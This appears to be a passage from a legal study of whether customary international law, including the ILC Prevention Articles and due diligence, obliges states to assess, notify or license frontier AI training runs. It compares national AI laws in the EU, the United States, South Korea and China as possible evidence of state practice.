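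Proving custom requires evidence of both general practice and opinio juris, the belief that the practice is legally required. Opinio juris is often harder to prove. Almost every country with nuclear power stations licenses them, but a government may do this to protect its own citizens who live nearby. The practice supports a customary duty to license hazardous activities only if governments think that international law requires them to license. A custom binds even states that took no part in creating it, unless they objected persistently while it was forming. Objecting later does not exempt a state.

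### The duties to prevent harm and assess risk

The duty to prevent harm in Article 3 has the best support as customary law. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice applied a river treaty but also described prevention as a customary rule that originates in the due diligence a state owes in its own territory. The Court derived this from its earlier decisions, including *Corfu Channel*, without relying on the Prevention Articles.

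A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea used the Articles more directly in 2011, when it considered what a state must do when it sponsors a company to mine the deep seabed. The chamber quoted Article 3 and its Commentary to explain due diligence. This is probably the clearest judicial endorsement of the Articles, although the chamber used them to interpret a duty that already existed under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

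The 2025 climate opinion of the International Court of Justice confirmed that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is customary. Penelope Ridings (2025), the Commission's Special Rapporteur on due diligence, notes in *Due Diligence in International Law* that many states had argued much the same in their written statements, which is evidence of what states believe the law to be. The law of the sea tribunal's 2024 climate opinion adds less support for a customary duty, since the tribunal was mainly interpreting a treaty. Both courts called the standard of due diligence "stringent", but Ridings points out that neither explained how a stringent standard differs from an ordinary one.

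The duty to assess impact, in Article 7, is also well supported. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice held that general international law requires an assessment where a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The Court reasoned that states had widely accepted the practice, but it left the content of the assessment to national law. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber agreed that the duty was customary and extended it to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. In its 2015 joint judgment on Nicaragua's dredging of a river and Costa Rica's road beside it, the Court dropped the restriction to industrial activities.

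National practice is also extensive. The UN special rapporteur Astrid Puentes Riaño has counted more than 180 national laws and regional treaties that include environmental impact assessments, according to the Order of Malta's *Counsellor Mrs Marissa Blackett responds to Special Rapporteur Ms Astrid Puentes Riano*. Not all of them require a government to consider harm abroad.

Judge Joan Donoghue was more cautious in her separate opinion in 2015. She accepted that custom requires due diligence to prevent significant cross-border environmental harm, and that this can call for an assessment. But she doubted that enough state practice and opinio juris existed to support detailed rules about when and how a state must carry one out. John Dugard, whom Costa Rica had chosen as a judge for the case, disagreed. He thought the duty to assess was a separate rule. He warned that if it were only part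 of due diligence, a state that skipped the assessment could argue afterwards that no harm had occurred and so no duty had arisen.

Dugard's approach gives the firmer duty, but that duty is to assess *environmental* impact, which an AI developer's government could say has nothing to do with pathogens or hacking. Donoghue's approach requires the government to do whatever a careful state would do about the risk in question, which would surely include having someone examine a dangerous model. However, that approach only helps if the duty of due diligence covers such risks.

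### Notification and consultation

Customary law supports Articles 8 and 9 only under two conditions. In the 2015 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state must notify and consult the state at risk if an impact assessment confirms a risk of significant harm and if doing so is necessary to decide on precautions. Costa Rica had not carried out the assessment, so the Court saw no need to consider whether the rule required it to notify Nicaragua.

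The Court examined a similar question more closely in 2022, in a dispute between Chile and Bolivia over the waters of the Silala. Neither country had joined the 1997 convention on shared rivers, so only the parts that reflected custom could bind them. The Court found that the duty to notify and consult about planned measures that risked significant harm was customary. It did not accept as customary a broader article requiring states to consult about the possible effects of any planned measure, harmful or not. One reason was that the Commission's commentary on that article cited no state practice or judicial decisions to show that it was already law.

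*Silala* shows why a state cannot assume that every article in a Commission text has the same legal status. Two neighbouring articles in the same treaty, written by the same drafters, had different status. The case also suggests that a court might not accept the more detailed parts of the Prevention Articles as custom. The Commission chose the wait of up to six months in Article 8 and the right in Article 11 to ask for a project's suspension during talks, and no court has found that custom requires either.

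The compulsory fact-finding in Article 19 is the clearest example of a new proposal. Pemmaraju recalls that many Commission members opposed any compulsory dispute settlement, but agreed on fact-finding because it might help states avoid disputes. Under general international law, a state has to take part in such a procedure only if it has consented.

### Prior authorization

The duty of prior authorization in Article 6 is harder to establish as custom, and it is the duty that would most change how governments treat frontier training. The International Court of Justice has not had to decide the point. In the 2015 cases, Nicaragua and Costa Rica were carrying out the works themselves, so nobody asked whether they should have licensed a private company. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay had authorized the mills, and Argentina complained that it had done so before giving proper notice.

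The case law offers some indirect support for treating prior authorization as custom. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court wrote that due diligence includes administrative control over private operators. It also left states to define the content of an assessment in their legislation or in the authorization process for each project, which assumes that such a process exists. Iran called prior authorization an undisputed principle in 2022, which is further evidence, though Micronesia left it out of its list of the parts of the Articles that reflect custom.

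A state could perhaps satisfy the customary duties without requiring permission. For example, a country might forbid companies to start a hazardous training run until they have filed an independent assessment, and let an agency stop any run it considers too dangerous. This would fall short of Article 6, because a run could go ahead without government approval if the agency did nothing. But it might count as due diligence if the agency had enough staff to read the assessments in time.

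Even if no general rule requires permits, due diligence might require one for an activity that could kill a million people, because a good government would hardly let the operator decide whether to begin. Anyone who relies on this argument must show that the particular training run is that dangerous, whereas under Article 6 a risk of significant harm is enough.

The table grades the main duties by how well customary law supports them for environmental harm, where nearly all the evidence comes from.

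| Article | Duty | Support in custom | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Prevent harm or minimize the risk | Strong | A duty of effort, not of result |
| 4 | Cooperate in good faith | Strong | Leaves the form of cooperation open |
| 5 | Adopt laws and monitor operators | Good, as part of due diligence | Each state chooses its own system |
| 6 | Require prior authorization | Uncertain | States may license for domestic reasons |
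| 7 | Assess the risk first | Good | National law decides the content |
| 8 and 9 | Notify and consult | Good, once an assessment confirms a significant risk | Only where needed to choose precautions |
| 8 | Wait up to six months for a reply | Weak | The Commission chose the period |
| 11 | Reconsider and suspend on request | Weak | Little practice outside treaties |
| 17 | Warn of an emergency | Good | The state has to know of the danger |
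| 19 | Accept fact-finding | Very weak | States normally have to consent |

### Whether the environmental rules reach a new technology

For AI, these grades are only a starting point, since the cases concerned rivers, seabed mining and the climate. If international law is technology-neutral, as Dias and Coco argue, that difference would matter fairly little. Customary rules rarely list the technologies they cover, and states do not have to build up a new practice for each new technology. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice applied rules on the conduct of war that predated them. The 2011 seabed opinion likewise applied a customary duty to an industry that had hardly begun.

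Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's first rapporteur on the topic, made a still broader claim in 1983. In a passage that Pemmaraju quotes, he wrote that all state practice showed a duty to contain a danger arising in one's territory, and he did not limit this duty to pollution. But he also admitted that states usually settled such problems by setting aside the question of their legal rights. When a government pays compensation or accepts a safeguard without conceding that the law requires it, its conduct counts as state practice but provides little evidence of opinio juris.

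Technology-neutrality also leaves open what kind of harm the rule covers. Seabed mining was a new activity, but the chamber was concerned with harm to the marine environment, which the law already addressed. A model that shuts down a foreign power grid causes a different kind of harm. Whether the rule covers that harm depends on whether states owe a general duty of due diligence, of which environmental prevention is one example, or only separate duties in the fields where they have accepted them.

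Governments have argued for years about whether they are legally bound to prevent harmful cyber activity from their territory, and they still disagree. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) explains that a group of government experts agreed in 2015, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful acts with computers. A 2021 report added that states should take feasible steps to stop such acts once they know of them, but it did not call for states to monitor everything on their networks.

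France, Germany, Japan and the African Union have treated due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. The United States stated in 2021 that it had not identified the practice and opinio juris needed for a general obligation of due diligence. Britain took a similar view of cyberspace that year, and took the description of due diligence as a non-binding norm to suggest that states had not yet accepted a specific customary rule. These two statements matter more here because leading AI developers are based in both countries. They do not by themselves prevent a customary rule from forming, but the American statement could help the United States show that it had objected in time.

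The British inference is questionable, because a state can support a voluntary norm and also believe that an older legal duty covers the same conduct, as the *Corfu Channel* rule arguably does. But even if the cyber norm were binding, it would be of limited use for AI training because, like that rule, it applies only once a state knows about a wrongful act.

The Commission is now trying to resolve this question, and took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. Ridings has found support both for treating due diligence as a standalone duty and for treating it only as a standard of conduct that applies to other duties. The 2025 climate opinion did not settle the matter. In a lecture announcement, Ridings asks whether the Court has made possible a general obligation not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or has limited due diligence to a standard of conduct.

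In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) warns against using environmental law as the template for other fields merely because it has the most detailed practice. An earlier study group of the International Law Association gave up because it lacked a method that worked across fields. Oyarzábal suggests dividing the law into a broad rule against harming other states, a principle of prevention that elaborates this rule for the environment, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has complied with that principle.

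If that division is right, the broad rule could apply to AI, but the threshold of significant harm and the duty of impact assessment would apply only in environmental law. A government would then have to take some care to prevent AI developers on its territory from doing serious damage abroad, but it would not have to follow any particular procedure.

This seems close to the best reading of the present law, at least for physical harm. It would be strange if a state had to stop a smelter's fumes from damaging a neighbour's trees but could ignore a known danger that a company on its territory would start an epidemic in the neighbouring state. *Corfu Channel* concerned sailors killed by mines, so the underlying duty has never been purely environmental. Courts based the duties to assess, notify and consult on environmental practice, however. To apply them to AI, courts would need either similar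 practice for AI or a convincing argument that due diligence requires the same steps whatever the source of danger.

Biological harm may be the easiest kind to count as environmental harm. In the 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice described the environment as including "the very health of human beings". An engineered pathogen spreading through a foreign population could fit that description, even if a model had helped to design it, whereas an attack on a bank's computers could not.

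### Where custom is wider or narrower than Article 1

Article 18 of the Prevention Articles preserves any other obligations that states have under treaties or customary international law. If an activity falls outside the Articles because it does not meet one of the four criteria in Article 1, the state may therefore still be bound by a customary duty with different limits.

Custom may be wider than the Articles in several ways. The International Court of Justice did not make "physical consequences" a separate condition when it described the customary duty of prevention, so a claimant relying on custom would not have to show that the activity itself has a physical quality, as the Commission requires. Custom also covers harm to the global environment, as the 2025 opinion confirmed, whereas the 2001 Articles, according to the Institute of International Law, address harm in places under another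 state's jurisdiction or control. Oyarzábal reports that several states argued in the climate proceedings that due diligence should apply without a minimum threshold of significant harm and should extend beyond the environment. The customary duty could be wider still if states accept that argument.

In other respects custom is probably narrower than the Articles. The Articles expressly protect persons and property as well as the environment, so a death in a hospital that lost power counts as harm, whatever "environment" means. Under the customary rule that courts have applied, a claimant would have to argue that "environment" covers such a death or rely on the more disputed general duty. Custom also lacks most of the deadlines and details that make the Articles' procedures useful.

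A court should not let a state complaining about a foreign training run combine the broad scope of custom with the detailed procedures of the Articles. For example, the state should not be able to rely on *Corfu Channel* to avoid the physical requirement and then demand a six-month wait under Article 8. The Commission wrote those procedures for the limited class of activities in Article 1, and nobody has shown that states accepted them for anything broader. The complaining state would have a better chance if it asked only that the host government find out what the model can do and take reasonable precautions against any serious danger it finds.

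## National AI rules as evidence of state practice

By December 2026 several governments had laws aimed at the most capable AI models, and the United States was testing such models without a federal law. None seems to require a company to get permission before starting a frontier training run. Most ask developers for information, such as a plan for managing risks, a report on each new model and prompt notice of accidents. China comes closest to a permit system, but its rules concern services offered to the Chinese public and the content those services might produce.

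If enough governments licensed AI training because they thought international law required it, prior authorization could become a requirement of customary law. Even without such a requirement, national rules may help show how much care a good government takes with this technology.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model trained with less computation because of its abilities or its number of users.

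The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends and, on a literal reading of the rule, before it begins. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer.

Under Article 55 the developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

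The EU AI Act grants strong powers, but they depend on the European market. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a company markets a model or puts it into service. A company that trained a dangerous model in France and used it only for its own research would mostly escape the rules, but they would apply to an American company that trained one in Texas and sold access in Paris. The Act also defines systemic risk by its effects in the EU. An epidemic would count because it would reach Europe, but an attack on Brazil's power grid alone probably would not. In the terms of the Prevention Articles, the EU is acting mostly as a State likely to be affected, protecting itself, and much less as a State of origin protecting others.

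### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their model weights and decide on internal use. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use.

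SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition is not limited to victims in any particular place, so a developer's framework should in principle cover an epidemic that starts in Indonesia. But the law does not require anyone to warn Indonesia, because developers send their reports to Californian officials, who may pass them to other American authorities.

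New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds that its definitions largely match those in California's SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California usually gives 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. As first passed, the RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the bill's closest provision to a limit on dangerous models, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it. Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent audits but does not require permits either.

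### American federal policy since 2023

The US federal government once had a rule that applied to AI training itself. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report current and planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a statute about supplies for national defence. Companies did not need permission under the order to train a model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

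Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary system. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can ask about a model still under development. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

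The system soon looked less voluntary. A CNBC report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

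In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. By early December, the Super Intelligence Force, a federal body Trump had announced in the autumn, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

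Congress has been slower. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would turn much of the state approach into federal law. Its provisions include published risk plans, incident reports, outside audits and penalties, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors drew the separate FRONTIER Act from the draft in July. As of 17 September, the House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

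*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three tougher proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. It would also let the regulator limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include the compute for a training run. The third proposal, a revised FRONTIER Act, has no binding federal safety standards. None of these bills had become law.

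### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up accident monitoring, and send the results to the science ministry. To identify these systems, the government's decree combines a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations with tests of how advanced the system is and how much it could affect people. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (about $20,000). The law covers acts abroad if they affect South Korea's market or users, but has no similar provision for South Korean models that affect foreigners.

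Under China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilizing people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the regulator can send a filing back, and companies wait for acceptance before launch. This makes filing more than mere notice, and much closer to authorization than anything in the EU or American statutes.

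However, most of the 31 risks in China's standard for these assessments concern forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. There is no compute threshold, and the Measures do not apply to research or to services not offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model skilled at hacking and offer it only to foreigners without filing under these rules. The Prevention Articles, by contrast, concern harm to other states.

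China has also published a national AI safety framework that deals with extreme risks. GCSP reports that the framework, issued by a national standards committee, sets a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations. The tier shows official concern about such systems, but the framework is guidance and does not require a permit.

### Britain, Japan and permits that did not last

Britain has no law on frontier models. In 2024 the government promised to set requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it now intends to seek international agreement before passing its own law. Its AI Security Institute tests models that companies provide voluntarily. Japan's 2025 AI law calls for companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties for those that do not.

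India's government was one of two that tried requiring permission. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the requirement with advice to label such models. The ministry was mainly worried about bias, unlawful content and interference in elections.

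The other attempt concerned exports. In January 2025, during Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department adopted a rule that would have required a licence to send certain unpublished model weights abroad if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule did require a permit for an activity that could create danger abroad. But its purpose was to keep advanced AI away from American rivals, and it exempted openly published weights, which people in those rival countries could also obtain. That exemption makes it unlikely that the government was trying to protect foreigners from harm.

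### The rules compared

The table includes one draft and one revoked order because both show how American policy has changed.

| Rule | Trigger | When duties apply | State permission | Harm abroad | Foreign states told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Notice possibly before training; other duties mainly around release and afterwards | No, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Only if it also affects the EU | No |
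| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Standing risk plan; report by release; incidents afterwards | No | Yes, since the definition has no territorial limit | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No | Yes, on the same basis | No |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations, plus capability and impact | Throughout the system's life | No | Not expressly | No |
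| China's Interim Measures | Public services that could shape opinion | Before launch | Yes, in practice | No | No |
| US framework under the June 2026 order | Classified tests of hacking ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Not in law; disputed in practice | The order aims to protect American systems | Not required by the order |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $50 million revenue; more duties for large developers | By release and afterwards, with audits every six months | No | Yes, on a similar definition | No, reports go to American regulators |
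| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological data | Before and during training | No | Mainly harm to the United States | No |

The clearest pattern is in the last column. These governments collect information about dangerous models for their own use, but none has made it a legal duty to warn other countries when a model may endanger them. Custom may support notification about rivers and factories, but states almost never notify each other about AI training.

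### Notice, transparency and authorization

Most duties in the table require companies to notify officials or inform the public, but not to obtain authorization. The EU's power to withdraw a model is stronger than a notice requirement, but the company still makes the first decision.

The developer in the earlier example, which plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, could train in California and sell access worldwide without needing any official's approval to start the run. Californian law would require it to publish a framework beforehand, and EU law would probably require a notice. If it planned to serve South Korea, it would also have to manage risks throughout the system's life. It would need to file in China only if it planned to serve the public there. Anything the US federal government asked for would be voluntary.

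If the same company planned a run with a tenth of that compute, it would still be five times the EU's threshold but below those in California, New York and South Korea. An established developer would still have duties because of its larger models. If the company offered the new model only in the United States, the EU's rules would not apply either. Governments therefore disagree about both which models need attention and what developers must do.

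### Whether the practice is general and consistent

The International Law Commission's non-binding *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) describe how to establish that a custom exists. Under them, a practice is general only if it is widespread, representative and consistent. The Commission's commentaries on the conclusions give more detail on how to weigh evidence.

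The laws in the table at least formally cover about 30 states: the EU's 27 members, the United States through some of its states, South Korea and China. The EU's conduct can count as practice because its members have given it powers they would otherwise use themselves. The International Law Commission set no minimum number of states, and a practice does not have to be old, though some time must pass before it becomes custom. The lack of frontier AI laws in most countries is weaker evidence against a general practice than it looks, because inaction counts only when it is deliberate, and a country with no frontier developer has had no opportunity to license one.

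The larger problem is that these laws do different things. The 2018 commentaries require the practices being compared to be similar, so China's control of chatbot content should not count as support for a duty to prevent epidemics. If China's filing system is excluded, no current law in the table requires permission.

Whether state practice supports the proposed rule depends on how the rule is worded. Practice in the EU, South Korea and three American states supports a rule that a state must make frontier developers assess the risk of catastrophe, and this practice might become general within a few years. No practice supports a rule that a state must license frontier training.

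### The states where companies train frontier models

The Commission gives particular importance to the practice of "specially affected States", those most involved in an activity or most concerned with the rule. Its example for foreign investment includes both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. For AI, the equivalent of the exporters would be the few states where companies train frontier models, above all the United States and China. The equivalent of the recipients could be every country that a model might harm. The Commission warned that the term does not refer to a state's power, so American practice matters because many of the developers are in the United States.

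California's law counts as conduct of the United States, because state practice includes what a country's territorial units do. But the Commission gives more weight to the central government than to territorial units, and here the two disagree. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress did not fully share his view, since the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Federal policy has also moved from compulsory reports to no reports and then to pre-release tests in under two years. The Commission would give less weight to a country's practice when it varies like this.

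If Conner is right that the American system works as a licence, the world's leading AI country would supply the state practice that is otherwise missing. But this practice is hard to use as evidence, because under the 2018 commentaries practice must be known to other states before it can help form a custom, and the framework is unpublished. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reports that many details of the process remained confidential. Foreign governments know from the press that some control exists, but they cannot tell what it requires or whether a company may refuse. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American practice would hinder the information sharing that Articles 8 and 12 call for.

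The system also concerns access to a finished or nearly finished model. Even if the system were published and compulsory, it would be evidence only for a duty to control release, because it would leave decisions about training to the companies.

The Commission adds that conduct is more likely to reflect a legal belief when it goes against the state's own interests. This weakens the European evidence a little, because few frontier developers are European and the AI Act mostly affects foreign companies. An American or Chinese law that restricted domestic developers to protect people in other countries would be much stronger evidence.

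### Whether governments think international law requires these rules

None of the AI rules in the EU, the United States, China or South Korea gives a customary duty to protect other countries as its reason. The EU wanted common rules for its market and protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Trump's June order refers to national security and American dominance in AI. China's Measures cite national security and the public interest. South Korea wanted to protect people and help its industry compete.

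The AI Act's preamble comes closest to invoking a duty under international law. It refers to international approaches that have drawn attention to deliberate misuse and to problems in keeping models under human control, but these are shared policy concerns. The International Law Commission would give much more weight to a statement that international law requires the measure, such as one made by a minister introducing a bill.

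The existence of national AI laws does not by itself show that governments believe international law requires them. The laws' silence about custom does not prove that governments reject a customary duty either, because domestic laws rarely mention custom. A parliament that licenses chemical plants, for example, does not usually explain that it is also protecting neighbouring states as international law demands.

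The evidence suggests, by contrast, that the American framework is mere usage, the Commission's term for a practice that states feel free to follow or abandon, because Washington describes its testing as voluntary. Section 3(c) of the June order rejects licensing as domestic policy, but it only limits what officials may do under that part of the order and does not address international law. It would therefore probably not make the United States a persistent objector, because an objection must be clearly expressed and made known to other states.

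Other governments' silence is also weak evidence. No state seems to have formally accused another of breaking international law by letting a company train a frontier model without a permit. Under the 2018 conclusions, silence can show acceptance if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government that learns of a training run from a product launch could not have objected beforehand. Many governments also depend on American or Chinese companies for AI, so they may stay silent for reasons unrelated to law.

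The Commission accepts that a limited number of states can develop a customary rule that binds only them. The United States and China could create such a rule between themselves if both required licences for their most capable models and each told the other that it considered itself legally obliged to do so. So far they have at most agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents.

### Whether similar thresholds show a shared view

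GCSP published the best-developed case that governments are converging. It argues that policymakers in very different political systems have identified the same few dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. They have also chosen similar thresholds, and most want models tested before public release.

Officials in South Korea and California have little reason to worry about the same unlikely catastrophes unless they find the evidence at least plausible. A government that copies another's definition may also have been persuaded by it.

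But some of the agreement comes from a common source. The figure of 10²⁶ was in Biden's 2023 order before it appeared in American state law, South Korea's decree or the Great American AI Act. The New York and Illinois definitions closely resemble California's, and the federal draft follows all three. The five laws therefore don't reflect independent judgements that models become dangerous at that point. Lawmakers also had a practical reason to reuse the figure, because companies already knew how to measure against it.

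GCSP's examples of testing before release also include two frameworks from outside government, one by Shanghai AI Lab with the organization Concordia and the other by G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. The Commission does not count private conduct as state practice, though a government's reaction to it may count. Shanghai AI Lab and G42 have close links to their governments, but those links alone do not make their safety policies acts of state.

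Governments also agree more on the danger than on the remedy. Two governments can both fear that a model will help someone make a virus, but one may ask for a report while the other demands control over access. Their shared fear is useful evidence that they recognize a hazard, but it does not establish that they accept a legal duty to require authorization for the activity.

### Deregulation and official warnings

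At a summit in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They wrote that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They agreed that many of the risks were international and promised to cooperate. California's legislature also named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns in SB 53 if developers do not take reasonable precautions.

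Governments did not accept any duty to license or notify in these statements, and the declaration was a political document. The statements and the declaration matter legally as evidence of what governments knew. A government that signed the declaration would find it hard to argue later that no properly informed observer in 2026 could have seen the danger.

The United States still has that knowledge, despite its retreat from regulation in 2025. It revoked its reporting rule and, along with Britain, declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration that February. But it cited reasons such as innovation and competition with China, and in 2026 it built a classified programme to find out how well models can hack. The government that has most firmly rejected mandatory licences has thus also concluded that some models need official testing before others may use them.

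Deregulation counts against a customary duty of authorization. The June order, the abandoned export licence and the revoked reporting rule were deliberate choices by the state with the most frontier developers. Enacting any of the three bills described by Hashim and colleagues would weaken that evidence. However, the MONITOR Act would license only release. The SAFE AI Act could reach further into training, but most of its measures would not apply for 18 months.

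### National rules as a measure of due care

National rules have a second use that does not depend on opinio juris. If states already owe a duty of due diligence for dangers such as engineered epidemics, what other governments do is relevant to how much care a good government would take.

Suppose a country with cheap electricity attracts a foreign developer, has no AI law, and never asks what the company is training. Before 2024 its government could have said that nobody knew what to ask for. By December 2026 it could copy California's list of catastrophic risks or the EU's duties to test models and secure their weights. Companies already do much of this work for other regulators, so requesting the results would take the government and the developer little effort. A government that did not even ask would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care.

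If most governments ask only for paperwork, a host state could also use this reasoning to argue that due diligence requires nothing more. Britain's similar argument did not persuade the *Alabama* tribunal. Common practice can therefore show that a precaution is feasible, but it does not make weak precautions sufficient. A court could still find that an exceptionally dangerous training run needed a permit, even though no government yet requires one.
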